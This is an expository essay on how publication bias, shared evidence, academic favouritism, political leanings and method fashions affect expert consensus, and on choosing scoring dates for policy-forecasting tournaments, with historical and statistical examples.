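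Some meta-analysts now correct for publication bias themselves. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the effectiveness of social norms messaging* (2025), which covers messages about what other people do, used RoBMA as a check because of the findings about nudges. If this becomes standard, forecasts of what experts will conclude should move closer to forecasts of the true effect. But the original dispute about nudges continues, and Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (September 2026) re-examined the same 447 effects.

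## Whether fields correct themselves, and how long it takes

The corrected estimate for nudges came out within months of the original. If every field corrected itself that quickly, forecasters could ignore publication bias on any question scored a few years ahead. Hanson's case for betting on a distant consensus assumes only that the correction comes before the bets are judged.

The economist Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that a shortage of experimental evidence makes the social sciences slower to discard false theories but doesn't stop them from doing so. *Persistence of false paradigms in low-power sciences* (Akerlof and Michaillat, 2018) uses a model to examine that claim. If Friedman was right, a tournament organiser who worries about bias can deal with it by setting a late enough scoring date, but that won't work if some errors last for ever.

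### More experts reading the same evidence

Condorcet's jury theorem is one reason to trust a large panel. If each member is right more than half the time, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that the majority is right approaches certainty as the panel grows. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, point out that this requires a new, independent piece of evidence for every new member. Real jurors share the same evidence, so if the wind blows an innocent person's hair onto a crime scene, all of them hear the same misleading evidence.

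Suppose someone knows that a defendant is guilty and learns that the first ten jurors have voted to acquit. That person should expect the eleventh to acquit too, because ten wrong votes suggest that the evidence is misleading. Under Condorcet's assumptions, the ten votes would not help predict the eleventh.

In Dietrich and List's model, the truth affects jurors' votes only through the evidence. They imagine an ideal observer who gives the best possible reading of the evidence without knowing the truth, and assume that each juror has a better than even chance of agreeing with that observer. As the jury grows, the majority becomes almost certain to agree with the ideal observer, so the majority's chance of being right approaches the chance that the evidence isn't misleading.

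Research fields are often in the same position, because a hundred labour economists will mostly have read the same evaluations. In the table below, experts with separate evidence are each right 60% of the time. Experts with shared evidence each have a 60% chance of reading it as the ideal observer would, and that evidence points to the truth 80% of the time.

| Number of experts | Majority is right, separate evidence | Majority is right, shared evidence |
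|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 56% |
| 11 | 75% | 65% |
| 101 | 98% | 79% |
| 1,001 | over 99.9% | 80% |

Even a unanimous panel can't exceed the limit set by the evidence its members share. If a policy had even odds of working beforehand, a unanimous "works" verdict from an enormous panel would raise the probability to at most 80%. Dietrich and List note that if a court demands more certainty than the evidence can give, even a unanimous jury of ten million can't justify a conviction. Shared evidence keeps a jury of any size from approaching certainty, whereas in earlier models, where jurors followed opinion leaders, that influence usually only slowed the approach.

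A real field could do worse than 80%, because the model assumes that most experts read every body of evidence well. If most of them take published estimates at face value when an ideal observer would discount them, a larger panel is more likely to be wrong than a smaller one. If each expert had a 40% chance of reading the evidence as an ideal observer would, a panel of 101 would reach the ideal reading only about 2% of the time.

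Setting the scoring date ten years later will help if researchers produce a new kind of evidence in that time, but not if more experts simply read the old studies.

### How a false claim becomes a fact

New studies can also push a field in the wrong direction. *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* (Nissen, Magidson and colleagues, 2016) models a community that tests one claim repeatedly. Its members revise their belief after each published result, and stop testing once they are sure enough to accept the claim as fact or discard it. They apply probability theory correctly, but don't know that journals print fewer negative results than positive ones.

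Suppose a research community initially gives a false claim a 50% chance of being true. Tests come out positive 5% of the time when a claim is false and 60% of the time when it is true. Each published positive result then multiplies the odds that readers give the claim by 12 (0.60/0.05), and each published negative result multiplies them by about 0.42 (0.40/0.95). Researchers run 200 tests and get 10 positive and 190 negative results. If journals print all the positive results and a fifth of the negative ones, readers end up giving the claim a 0.03% chance of being true. If journals print only a tenth of the negative ones, readers end up 99.98% sure that the false claim is true.

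In the paper's calculations with these error rates and strict standards of proof, a false claim is likely to become accepted as fact unless negative results are at least 20% as likely as positive ones to be published. Some fields fall short of that threshold. Nissen and colleagues cite an analysis of antidepressant trials registered with the US drug regulator. Journals had published 37 of the 38 positive trials as positive, but only three of the 24 negative trials as negative. They had published another five negative trials as positive.

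Demanding more evidence before accepting a claim may not keep a field from accepting false ones. When journals publish too few negative results, each new paper on average raises belief in the false claim, so waiting for more papers tends to strengthen the error. If the false-positive rate is 25% and journals publish fewer than about 30% of negative results, a stricter standard makes the field more likely to accept the false claim.

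The share of negative results that journals must publish to correct a false claim also rises if researchers try several analyses and report only the one that worked. Suppose the reported false-positive rate is 5% but the real rate is 25%, and tests detect true effects 80% of the time. Belief in a false claim would then rise on average even if journals published half of all negative results.

In the model, true claims are almost always accepted as facts, so most errors are false claims that get accepted. A forecaster who trusts the model should expect a field to endorse too many claims rather than too few. Waiting may not fix this, because journal editors seldom want papers that test what everybody already believes.

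Once most people believe a claim, though, a negative result is surprising, and journals may be keener to print it. Evolutionary biologists saw this with the hypothesis that animals with more symmetrical bodies attract more mates. The first papers all reported strong associations, but a growing share of later ones found none. When Nissen and colleagues let the publication rate for negative results rise with belief in the claim in their model, false claims were accepted as fact much less often, though some still were.

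The model's most pessimistic results also depend on readers not knowing about publication bias. Readers who knew how many negative results were missing could adjust for them, as selection models are meant to do, and would reject the claim.

Another possible remedy is to repeat experiments and pool the results. In *Can the Behavioral Sciences Self-Correct?*, Romero (2016) simulated scientific communities that do this and found that whether their estimates converge on the correct value depends on the community's social structure. Romero names funding, experimenters' biases and publication norms as conditions that matter.

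Publication norms alone can make a large difference to whether a field corrects itself, because a community that publishes only significant positive results grows more confident in the same exaggerated estimate each time a study is repeated. Romero and Sprenger (2021) find that replacing significance tests with Bayesian statistics, which report how far the data should shift a belief, would remove important sources of exaggeration, though they don't expect this change alone to solve the problem.

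### Promoting people who agree

Akerlof and Michaillat model a field of scientists split between two competing schools of thought. One school describes the world better, but nobody knows which. Tenured scientists train students in their own school, and nobody ever switches. A randomly chosen tenured scientist then decides whether each candidate gets tenure.

Suppose evaluators with no favouritism would give tenure to 70% of candidates from the better school and 60% from the worse one. The gap is small because the field's tests are weak, so good theories produce only slightly better research. With mild favouritism, evaluators from the better school accept 76% of their own school's candidates and 48% of the other's. Evaluators from the worse school accept 72% of their own and 64% of the other's.

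If only 10% of tenured scientists belong to the better school, most of its candidates face an evaluator from the other side. About 65% of them get tenure, compared with 70% of candidates from the worse school, so the better school shrinks. If it starts with 30% of the tenured scientists, its candidates succeed 68% of the time against 65%, and it eventually takes over. The tipping point is

σ* = ½ [1 − (1 − α − β) / ((α + β) ε)]

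where α is the share of better-school candidates that unbiased evaluators reject (here 0.30), β is the share of worse-school candidates that they accept (0.60), and ε is the strength of the favouritism (0.20). This gives σ* = 22%.

Without favouritism, the better school always wins eventually, as Friedman expected, but this may take a long time. If each tenured scientist trains one candidate every ten years, the better school in this example needs about 440 years to grow from 10% of the field to 90%. In a field with stronger tests, where unbiased evaluators accept 90% of the better school's candidates and 40% of the other's, the same growth takes about 88 years. After a hundred years, the consensus would probably be right in the second field and still wrong in the first, even though the better school is growing in both.

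The model assumes that scientists never change their minds, so these times are too long for fields where they do. Some evidence suggests that established scientists do hold others back. Akerlof and Michaillat cite a study of fields in which a star scientist died prematurely. Afterward, the star's collaborators published much less, while outsiders published more, and other scientists cited the outsiders' work heavily.

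With favouritism, a field stuck on the worse theory can correct itself if its tests improve. In the example where the better school has 10% of the posts, the trend reverses if better tests cut the worse school's unbiased acceptance rate from 60% to 56%.

Good tests help only if the people who control promotion care about them, and the history of medicine has several examples where they didn't. In the 1830s the Paris physician Pierre Louis compared pneumonia patients bled early in the illness with similar patients bled later. The death rate was 76% higher in the early group. In the 1860s the physician John Hughes Bennett reported no deaths among 105 pneumonia patients treated without bloodletting in Edinburgh, where more than a third had died when bloodletting was standard. Yet a leading medical textbook still recommended some forms of bloodletting in 1909, and posthumous editions did so as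 late as 1942.

Surgeons were similarly slow to give up radical mastectomy, a disabling operation for breast cancer. In 1961 George Crile published matched statistics from the Cleveland Clinic in which the operation saved no more lives than simpler surgery. In 1968 it still accounted for 86% of surgical treatments for the disease. A randomised trial confirmed Crile's finding in 1981.

Trainees became breast surgeons by performing the standard operation well, so knowing Crile's results did not help their careers. In a tournament held in 1961, forecasters asked to predict the verdict of leading surgeons in 1971 would probably have been rewarded for the wrong answer. A panel of statisticians might have reached a different verdict in 1971, so the choice of panel members can matter as much as the choice of year.

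### The speed of light

Physics has much stronger tests than surgery had, and its consensus is easy to date because committees and individual specialists publish recommended values for constants such as the speed of light. In *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants*, Henrion and Fischhoff (1986) examined historical measurements and recommended values and found that the reported uncertainties were consistently too small. According to Overcoming Bias, 7% of 306 estimates of particle properties fell outside ranges that only 2% should have fallen outside. In seven other sets of estimates, the share outside such ranges was between 7% and 57%, with a median of 14%.

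Peirce chose the speed of light to illustrate how investigators converge on the truth. They did, but with some errors along the way. The value that physicists accepted around 1941 differed from today's by several times its stated error. Random error alone would rarely produce a difference that large, so the measurements behind it probably shared a bias.

A single experiment's error bar may leave out some sources of uncertainty. CCSP (2008), a draft report from the US Climate Change Science Program, notes that recommended values are meant to allow for them. The people who set these values face what Grégis (2018), in *Assessing accuracy in measurement*, calls a dilemma of safety versus precision. A wider range is more likely to contain the true value, but a narrower one is more useful if it's right.

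The 1941 consensus value for the speed of light was off by a tiny fraction, and physicists later corrected it. The value was excellent for most purposes, but a forecaster who used its stated error to estimate the likely size of B would have been far too confident. Policy researchers have less to check their estimates against than physicists do.

### Ego depletion

Ego depletion is the idea in psychology that using willpower on one task leaves less for the next. A 2010 meta-analysis estimated the effect at about 0.6 SD, but a 2016 multi-laboratory replication found an effect close to zero. Replication Index's *Assumption Checking Prevents Assumption Hacking in Multiverse Meta-Analyses* estimates that the true effect is probably under 0.1 SD, if it exists at all.

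The replication didn't end the argument, which continued beyond those six years. A second large preregistered test, whose organisers included believers in the theory, found no effect in 2021. Replication Index criticises a later article for still playing down the result by pointing to coordination errors and differences between the laboratories.

Statistical corrections for bias didn't settle the ego-depletion question either. In 2019, Carter and colleagues applied several methods to 116 ego-depletion studies and got average effects from −0.27 to 0.55 standard deviations. A tournament question about "the bias-corrected estimate in 2019" could have resolved almost anywhere in that range.

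Replication Index argues that the methods conflict less than they seem to, because some average over all the studies and others only over those with significant results. It also simulated literatures with no true effect and strong publication bias. In those simulations, a selection model never gave an average effect as high as the 0.33 SD it gave for the real studies. Either some of the real experiments had found a true effect, or researchers had skewed their results in ways that the simulation left out.

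Ego depletion is a famous example of a failed replication, but such failures are common. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) describes attempts to replicate 274 positive claims from papers published between 2009 and 2018. The new studies were large enough to detect effects of the original size almost every time, yet only 55% of the claims replicated. This result measures how often published claims were wrong rather than how often fields corrected them, because researchers may already have stopped believing some of the claims that failed.

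### Corrections that came quickly

Astronomers changed their minds quickly once they had telescopes. Copernicus published his theory that the Earth circles the Sun in 1543, but it had few converts for decades. When an observation didn't fit the old model, in which everything circles the Earth, astronomers could add another small circle to a planet's path. After 1609, Galileo's telescopes revealed moons orbiting Jupiter and phases of Venus like those of the Moon. These were much harder to fit into the old model, and Akerlof and Michaillat report that belief in the Copernican theory then spread rapidly. The correction was therefore quick only if it is timed from the telescope rather than from Copernicus's book.

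How much one new study changes a field's estimate also depends on how much researchers trust their older methods. Mikhaeil and colleagues account for this in a meta-analysis by giving each method its own unknown bias, which is expected to be smaller for more reliable methods. Suppose dozens of older studies agree closely on 0.15 SD, and then a new kind of trial finds 0.05 SD with a standard error of 0.03. If researchers think the old method could easily be wrong by 0.10 SD, and the new one by only 0.02 SD, the pooled estimate falls at once to about 0.06 SD. If they think the old method is as reliable as the new one, it falls only to about 0.13 SD.

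Their real example is David Card and Alan Krueger's 1994 minimum wage study, which compared employment changes on two sides of a state border. A conventional meta-analysis gives this study little weight in retrospect. The new method rates it as highly influential when it appeared, because it gave economists a reason to reconsider the methods behind earlier estimates.

A forecaster who expects a correction should ask whether anyone is about to run a better kind of study, and whether the field will consider it better. Surgeons had Crile's statistics for twenty years, and many objected in principle to using trials to choose treatments.

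### Support from independent groups

If shared evidence limits what a panel can know, claims with separate sources of support should be more reliable. Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans (2019) and Belikov, Rzhetsky and Evans (2022) used the independence of the groups supporting scientific claims to predict which claims are robust.

Suppose a claim starts with even odds, and any one group's evidence points to the truth 80% of the time. If three groups with unrelated methods all support the claim, the odds rise to 64 to 1, or about 98%. If the support comes from three papers by one group, and they share any error the group made, the odds rise only to 4 to 1, or 80%. A meta-analysis that treats the papers as independent gives the same result in both cases.

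Publication bias weakens this evidence too. If fifteen independent groups test a false claim, about three will support it by mistake. If journals print only those three, readers will see what looks like strong independent support. Groups that never work together may also share textbooks, data and perhaps AI tools.

Even so, a forecaster can measure independence now, without waiting for the consensus of 2076, and could use it to judge which of today's conclusions will probably last. It also helps in forecasting the effect itself, since a well-cited claim deserves a larger discount if it rests on a single laboratory.

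### Choosing a scoring date

These histories are a rough guide to how long an organiser might have to wait. The dates below are mostly from Akerlof and Michaillat. According to Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, Svante Arrhenius estimated the warming from human carbon emissions in 1896, probably about eighty years before scientists agreed on it.

| Idea | Early proposal or evidence | Turning point | Delay |
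|---|---|---|---|
| The Earth circles the Sun | 1543 | After 1609 | Over 60 years |
| Bloodletting harms patients | 1830s | After 1942 | Over 100 years |
| Economies can suffer from too little spending | 1887 | 1936 | 49 years |
| Carbon emissions warm the planet | 1896 | About 1976 | About 80 years |
| Continents drift | 1915 | 1960s | About 50 years |
| Radical mastectomy saves no extra lives | 1961 | 1981 | 20 years |

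A ten-year consensus would have been wrong about all six cases, and a hundred-year consensus would still have been unreliable on bloodletting. These cases aren't a random sample, though. Writers remember them because the corrections took so long, so they make science look slower than it usually is. The table is also biased in the other direction, because it can't include errors that experts still believe.

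Planned Obsolescence attributes part of the delay to science's strict rules about what counts as evidence, and compares them to the rules that keep hearsay out of court. These rules protect a field from bad arguments, but they also keep its members from acting on everything they know. The argument that future opinions should average out to the best present estimate assumed that future experts would weigh all their evidence correctly. If they instead wait for proof beyond reasonable doubt, their conclusions will tend to lag behind what the evidence suggests.

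An organiser can roughly quantify the choice. Suppose a pooled estimate is 0.10 SD too high, and the field has an even chance of finding and removing the whole bias in each 25-year period. The middle column of the next table shows the expected remaining bias, and the last column adds a 20% chance that the field never removes it.

| Years until scoring | Expected bias if correction is only slow | Expected bias if correction may never come |
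|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.076 SD | 0.081 SD |
| 50 | 0.025 SD | 0.040 SD |
| 100 | 0.006 SD | 0.025 SD |

For a ten-year question, the two columns are almost the same, so it makes little difference whether Friedman was right. After a century, the expected bias in the last column is four times that in the middle column. Moving the date from fifty to a hundred years removes about three-quarters of the remaining bias in the middle column but less than half in the last, a gain that may be too small to justify the longer wait.

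The question also has to stay the same during the wait. A ministry that wants to know how a training course affects people unemployed in 2026 learns little from a 2126 verdict on courses for people in jobs that don't exist yet. The question should therefore ask future experts to judge the effect on the 2026 group, using whatever they have learned since.

Organisers could instead tie the date to evidence, for example by scoring a forecast five years after the first large preregistered trial. The telescope is a good argument for this, because astronomers' opinions moved soon after the observations. But many questions would never get a trial. If researchers mostly test findings they already doubt, the findings that get scored will be unusually likely to be wrong, and forecasters will learn to be too sceptical about the rest.

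A tournament could also ask for the consensus at several dates. With the numbers above and a true effect of 0.05 SD, a forecaster who thinks the field will correct itself, but slowly, would predict about 0.13 SD in ten years, 0.08 SD in fifty and 0.06 SD in a hundred. If the tournament asked only for the ten-year figure, the ministry would get 0.13 SD and no sign that the forecaster thinks the present estimate is too high. With all three figures, the ministry can see this from the decline, and the organisers can still score the first forecast within a decade.

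## Disputed policy questions

A later scoring date helps only if experts are moving towards an answer. On gun laws, immigration and taxes, they may still be arguing decades from now, and many people suspect that experts' politics decide their conclusions. Critics of consensus forecasts say such questions should be treated as a special case because researchers have political views, their methods go in and out of fashion, effects differ by place and time, and verdicts often mix facts with values.

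### Seventy-three teams with the same data

In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* (2022), Breznau, Rinke and colleagues asked 161 researchers in 73 teams to test the claim that immigration reduces public support for social policies. Every team received the same survey data on political attitudes, covering 31 mostly rich countries in up to five waves between 1985 and 2016. The survey included six questions about what governments should provide, such as pensions and health care. The organisers recorded the researchers' own views on immigration beforehand and had each team submit a plan before running its analysis. They promised co-authorship to everyone who finished, so nobody needed a striking result to get published.

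Seventy-one teams produced 1,253 numerical estimates. A quarter were negative and statistically significant, about 17% were positive and significant, and the rest were indistinguishable from zero. The teams' written conclusions varied just as much. Some teams gave separate verdicts for two measures of immigration, so there were 89 verdicts in all. The teams rejected the claim in 54 of these, supported it in 23 and called it untestable with these data in 12.

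Breznau and colleagues found no significant link between a team's results and its members' expertise or prior views. Researchers' characteristics explained at most 1.2% of the variation in the estimates, and the design decisions the organisers could identify explained another 2.6%, leaving about 95% unexplained.

If each team's deviation is independent of the others', forecasts scored against a single team's result would be scored mostly on chance. The average of the 71 teams' results would be fairly stable, but it would keep any flaw in the survey they all used.

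In *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight* (2023), Engzell argued that the results look more chaotic than they are. The teams tested several hypotheses, since immigration may affect support for pensions differently from support for job creation. Much of the variation was between estimates from the same team. Most estimates were also close to zero, as they had been in the published study that every team first reproduced. In *Reply to Engzell* (2023), Breznau and Rinke answered that they wanted to recreate a common situation, in which researchers have a hypothesis and some data that seem suitable for testing it. They hadn't set out to replicate the published study or to find the best test.

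Forecasters in a tournament could easily have predicted the average roughly, but not what the next team would find. The organisers would also need a rule for choosing among each team's many estimates. *Heterogeneity in effect size estimates*, a review of such studies, left this study out because it wasn't clear which estimate to count for each team.

### Whether the teams' politics mattered

Breznau later changed his mind about whether the teams' political views influenced their results. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, argue that the first analysis hid this influence by holding the teams' modelling choices constant. If politics affects results through those choices, holding them constant removes the effect the analyst is looking for. It would be like testing whether wealth improves health by comparing only people with the same diet,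 housing and medical care.

The new analysis sorted the teams into 31 that favoured immigration, nine that opposed it and 31 in between. The teams had estimated how much support for social policy changes, in standard deviations (SD), when immigration rises by one SD. After adjusting for the researchers' disciplines, experience and team size, the pro-immigration teams' estimates were 0.027 SD higher than the moderate teams', and the anti-immigration teams' were 0.057 SD lower. Combinations of five modelling choices accounted for about two-thirds of the gap between the pro- and anti-immigration teams. One of the five choices was whether to measure immigration by the number of foreign-born residents or by the number of immigrants arriving each year.

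Auspurg and Brüderl (2026) soon challenged this result in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*. They reproduced the numbers but found that the result depended on what they call a coding error. Borjas and Breznau had compared teams with a similar mix of disciplines, and under their coding, four teams were the only ones in their category. Those teams had no others to be compared with, so their 80 estimates, which contradicted the hypothesis, effectively dropped out. When Auspurg and Brüderl put them back, the effect of ideology was no longer significant. A blog post on the exchange, *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, adds that they ran 84 versions of the analysis and found a significant effect only in the original and two close variants.

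Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, reply that the claim of a coding error is false and that their conclusions need no correction. The statistician Andrew Gelman was unimpressed by the evidence, noting in *The new rule in economics* that they marked results as significant at the 10% level in their article and at the 20% level in their reply. Some of his readers pointed out that economists often use 10%, though none defended 20%. But Gelman thinks an estimate can be evidence of an effect's direction without passing any significance threshold, provided nobody has selected it for being favourable.

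This experiment had only nine anti-immigration teams, probably too few to distinguish a modest political effect from none. It also isn't obvious which result each side would want. A reader of the blog post said that his libertarian friends favour immigration partly because it might reduce support for social programmes.

Suppose, though, that the published estimates are right. Their effect on the field's average would still be small:

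(31 × 0.027 − 9 × 0.057) / 71 ≈ 0.005 SD

The average of all 71 teams would be that much higher than the average of the moderates alone. If the nine anti-immigration teams had not joined, the gap would be about 0.014 SD. So a political lean wouldn't have moved this pooled estimate much, though it might explain why two particular teams disagree.

This calculation assumes that the moderates are unbiased, and it covers only how researchers analyze data that somebody else chose. Researchers normally choose their own questions too, and journals choose which answers to publish. Borjas and Breznau suspect that policy research attracts people who care strongly about the policy. A City Journal article on the study reports that fewer than one in ten participants wanted stricter immigration laws while half wanted looser ones, and warns that a scientific consensus can be biased.

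Participants also graded one another's research designs without knowing who had produced them or what results they had led to. On a standardised scale, the moderate teams averaged 0.35, the anti-immigration teams 0.03 and the pro-immigration teams −0.33. Borjas and Breznau think the graders may have preferred conventional designs, and they note that an unconventional design could still be closer to the truth. A forecaster predicting what other researchers will accept should favour the conventional result, whether or not it is closer to the truth.

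### Expectations that a whole field shares

Expectations can bias results even when no one chooses a model to suit their politics. In *There must be an error here!*, Ferman and Finamor (2025) gave applicants for research jobs at an international economic organisation a coding task in which a simple mistake led, at random, to either an expected or a surprising result. Applicants were almost 20% more likely to catch the mistake when the result surprised them. Uncaught mistakes will partly cancel out if half a field expects a policy to work and half expects it to fail, but they will mostly make the policy look effective if nearly everyone expects it to work.

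Quick feedback doesn't remove political bias either. *Even professional economists can't escape political bias* (Lakdawala, 2025) describes nearly 40 years of forecasts that economists made under their own names in a *Wall Street Journal* survey. Republican-leaning economists predicted stronger growth than Democrats did when a Republican was president, and their forecasts were less accurate as a result. The economists worked for banks, consulting firms and universities, and could check their forecasts against official figures.

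Loyalty to a profession's mainstream may affect experts' judgments as much as loyalty to a party. In *Who said or what said?*, Javdani and Chang (2023) asked 2,425 economists in 19 countries to judge statements by prominent economists, randomly varying the name shown with each statement. The economists agreed less with a statement when a less mainstream name replaced a mainstream one. Knowing the name can therefore help an economist predict colleagues' reactions, though it doesn't affect whether the statement is true.

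### How much economists agree

The best-known survey of economists' opinions offers little evidence that they divide into left and right. *Views among Economists* (Gordon and Dahl, 2013) analysed how a panel of prominent economists answered 80 statements about policy. The University of Chicago's business school convened the panel, with equal numbers from seven leading departments. Only 6% of answers contradicted the panel's majority view, and on 32 of the statements nobody contradicted it.

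This definition of consensus is generous because people who say they are uncertain don't count against it. The panel counted as having reached a consensus on whether the Federal Reserve's new policies of 2011 would add at least 1% to growth in 2012, when 54% disagreed, 41% were uncertain and nobody agreed. A stricter measure treats "agree", "disagree" and "uncertain" as three different answers, and by that measure 30% of responses differed from the most common answer to their question.

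Gordon and Dahl then looked for divisions along party lines. Panel members who had worked in Washington for the same party tended to agree with each other, but those who had worked for opposite parties were no more likely to disagree than any other pair. The most divisive question was whether cheap gas from fracking would significantly increase American exports. Panel members were almost evenly split between those who agreed, those who disagreed and those who were uncertain, with no obvious partisan pattern. In their summary, Gordon and Dahl call the remaining differences idiosyncratic.

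The blog post *IGM, Economic Consensus, and Partisan Bias* points out that nobody has published the panel members' political views, which leaves a gap in the evidence. (IGM is the panel's former name; the Clark Center runs it now.) If most members lean the same way, the absence of camps is expected and isn't evidence against a shared bias. A panel of only Democrats or only Republicans would pass the same test. So the study is good evidence that economists' disagreements aren't mostly partisan, but much weaker evidence that their agreements are free of politics.

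### A method that fell out of favour

A popular research method can mislead researchers of every political persuasion at once. States adopt many policies in different years, and researchers estimate the effects by comparing states that have adopted a policy with states that haven't. For years, they usually did this with a two-way fixed effects regression, which estimates a single effect for the policy after accounting for constant differences between states and nationwide changes from year to year. *Two-Way Fixed Effects Estimators with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille, 2020) found that 19% of the empirical articles in the *American Economic Review* from 2010 to 2012 had used this method.

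The problem is that early adopters also serve as a comparison for late adopters. For example, a hiring subsidy might raise employment by 1 percentage point in its first year and by 3 points in its second, with nothing else changing. State A adopts it in year 2 and state B in year 3.

| Change in employment since year 1 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 0 | +1 | +3 |
| State B | 0 | 0 | +1 |

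Between years 1 and 2, A gains 1 point and B gains nothing, so the comparison correctly gives an effect of 1. Between years 2 and 3, B adopts the subsidy and gains 1 point, but A gains 2 because its subsidy is now working better, so the comparison gives an effect of −1 for B's subsidy. The regression averages the two comparisons to get zero, although the subsidy raised employment everywhere it was tried.

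If the effect instead fades from 3 points in the first year to 1 in the second, the same regression gives 4 points, which is larger than the subsidy's actual effect anywhere. A forecaster who understood this in 2015 could have guessed the direction of the error in some literatures.

By about 2020 economists had worked out the problem and begun to switch to other methods. *Causal Panel Analysis under Parallel Trends* (Chiu, Lan, Liu and Xu, 2025) reanalysed 49 studies from leading political science journals to see how much the problem mattered. The newer methods usually gave qualitatively similar results but with much more uncertainty. Many of the studies had too little data to support a firm conclusion, and many offered little evidence that the states being compared would have followed similar paths without the policy. So the old method seems to have misled researchers more often about how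 sure they could be than about whether a policy helped or hurt. A forecaster could reasonably use a consensus from 2015 to predict the direction of many of these effects, but not to decide how confident to be.

### Effects that differ by place and time

A forecast of what experts will conclude can mislead the person using it even when the experts are right. Suppose a hiring subsidy raises employment by 4 percentage points where unemployment is high but lowers it by 1 point where jobs are plentiful, because the paperwork wastes firms' time. If 80% of the studies come from places with high unemployment, the pooled estimate is a 3-point increase. That average is correct for the places studied, but a ministry that relied on it to introduce the subsidy where jobs are plentiful would reduce employment.

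When a policy's effects differ by place, political opponents can each cite good evidence from different places. In the dispute over minimum wages, for example, a wage floor that hardly affects employers in a rich city may be far above what most firms pay in a poor town.

Some of the disagreement between the 73 teams may also be of this kind. Two of the five modelling choices that Borjas and Breznau identified were whether to include every available country and whether to include the 2016 survey. A team that leaves out some countries, or the most recent year, estimates a slightly different effect. Its result could be an honest answer to a different question, though the team might also have picked the countries because it liked the answer.

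A consensus forecast can account for this if the question names the place and the period, as the panel's question about growth in 2012 did. But fewer studies will bear on a narrower question, and experts are less likely to reach a consensus on it. In an effect forecast, the forecaster can adjust the estimate for local conditions even if no expert ever publishes a study of them, but the adjustment is the forecaster's own judgement and can be wrong.

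### Facts mixed with values

Suppose that twenty labour economists on a panel agree on all the facts about a training course. It costs £4,000 per person and raises the share of participants in work two years later by 5 percentage points, so each extra person in work costs £80,000. Twelve of the economists think this is worth it and eight don't. If the panel's organisers replace three of the twelve with equally well-informed economists who would rather spend the money on schools, the verdict changes from 12–8 in favour to 11–9 against, even though the course's cost and effect are the same.

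A forecaster who wants to predict an expert panel's vote on a disputed employment policy should study the panel's membership. But even a perfect forecast of the vote would be of little use to a ministry with its own values. Forecasts of the policy's cost and its effect on employment would be more useful, because ministers could then decide for themselves what a job is worth.

Values can also affect the answers to questions that look factual. According to the Clark Center's *US Economic Experts Panel* page, its polls since September 2022 have used only two words for the size of an effect, "measurable" and "substantial". An effect is substantial if it is large enough to matter for the behaviour involved. Fixed definitions help, but two economists who both expect a policy to raise employment by 2 points could still disagree about whether 2 points matter, so their answers could differ unless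 the poll asked for a number.

On some heated questions, values divide experts less than outsiders assume. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, surveyed gun-policy experts for *The Magnitude and Sources of Disagreement Among Gun Policy Experts* (2018). Those who favoured stricter laws and those who favoured looser ones had broadly similar aims, such as preventing deaths, but disagreed mainly about what the laws would do. That makes forecasting the laws' effects more valuable, because reliable evidence could in principle change people's minds.

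### Questions that never settle

A tournament that scores forecasts against a consensus has to drop the questions on which no consensus forms, so the scored questions are a biased sample. Gordon and Dahl's results suggest that questions with a large academic literature are more likely to be kept. Statements with a large literature drew about 25 percentage points fewer "uncertain" answers and 8 points fewer answers that contradicted the majority than statements with none. A question about fracking, on which there was little research, would probably have been dropped.

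In a hypothetical set of 100 policy questions, 40 are easy and 60 are hard. Experts settle 24 of the easy questions and 6 of the hard ones, and are right about all 30. A model predicts the direction of the effect correctly 90% of the time on easy questions and 60% on hard ones.

| | Easy | Hard | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled, and therefore scored | 24 | 6 | 84% |
| Never settled | 16 | 54 | 67% |
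| All questions | 40 | 60 | 72% |

The developers would see an accuracy of 84%, but the model is right only 67% of the time on questions that experts haven't settled, which are the ones people are most likely to ask it. Expert error doesn't cause this gap, since the experts made no mistakes on the questions they settled.

Training makes the problem worse if the model can't tell easy questions from hard ones. It will learn to be 84% confident in every answer, because that gives the best score on the 30 questions that count. On the other 70, its average squared error will be about 0.251, very slightly worse than the 0.25 it would always get by answering 50%.

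If the model can tell easy questions from hard ones, it can learn to be 90% confident on the easy ones and 60% on the hard ones. The organisers can also correct the accuracy figure by giving more weight to the kinds of question that are seldom settled. Each settled easy question then stands for 40/24, or about 1.7, easy questions, and each settled hard one stands for ten. The weighted accuracy is 72%, which is correct for the full set. But six questions now carry 60% of the weight, so one lucky answer among them moves the result by 10 points. The correction also assumes that the six hard questions experts settled are like the 54 they didn't, when they were probably less hard.

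### RAND's ratings of gun laws

Organisers could avoid dropping questions by scoring forecasts against verdicts that allow for "we don't know". RAND publishes such verdicts in *The Science of Gun Policy*, a review first published in 2018 and updated several times since. The reviewers pair each type of law with each outcome it might affect, such as background checks with suicides. For each pair, they exclude studies whose designs can't separate cause from correlation, then grade the remaining evidence.

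| Rating | What it requires, roughly |
|---|---|
| Inconclusive | Comparable studies disagree, or the only study finds an uncertain effect |
| Limited | At least one sound study finds a significant effect, even if others don't |
| Moderate | Two or more studies find significant effects in the same direction, and no equally good study contradicts them |
| Supportive | Three or more studies point in the same direction, using at least two independent data sets |

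Few of the more than 100 combinations in the first edition had been studied rigorously. One of the better-supported findings was that laws requiring people to store guns out of children's reach reduce self-inflicted gun injuries among young people. The review also found moderate evidence that "stand your ground" laws, which remove the duty to retreat before using deadly force, increase homicides. The second edition, in 2020, raised the evidence rating for gun homicides to "supportive".

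These ratings are a good target for forecasts of expert consensus because the rules are public, the reviewers apply them to every law in the same way, and neither side has consistently liked the results. They have two weaknesses as a stand-in for the laws' actual effects.

The ratings measure how much evidence there is, so a small effect can be well documented and a large one can go undetected. Suppose an assault-weapons ban would cut deaths in mass shootings by 20%. Such shootings are rare and the death toll varies widely from year to year, so a typical study might have a standard error of 25 percentage points. Only about one study in eight would then find a significant effect, and the rating would probably stay inconclusive for a long time. A reader who took "inconclusive" to mean "doesn't work" would be seriously mistaken.

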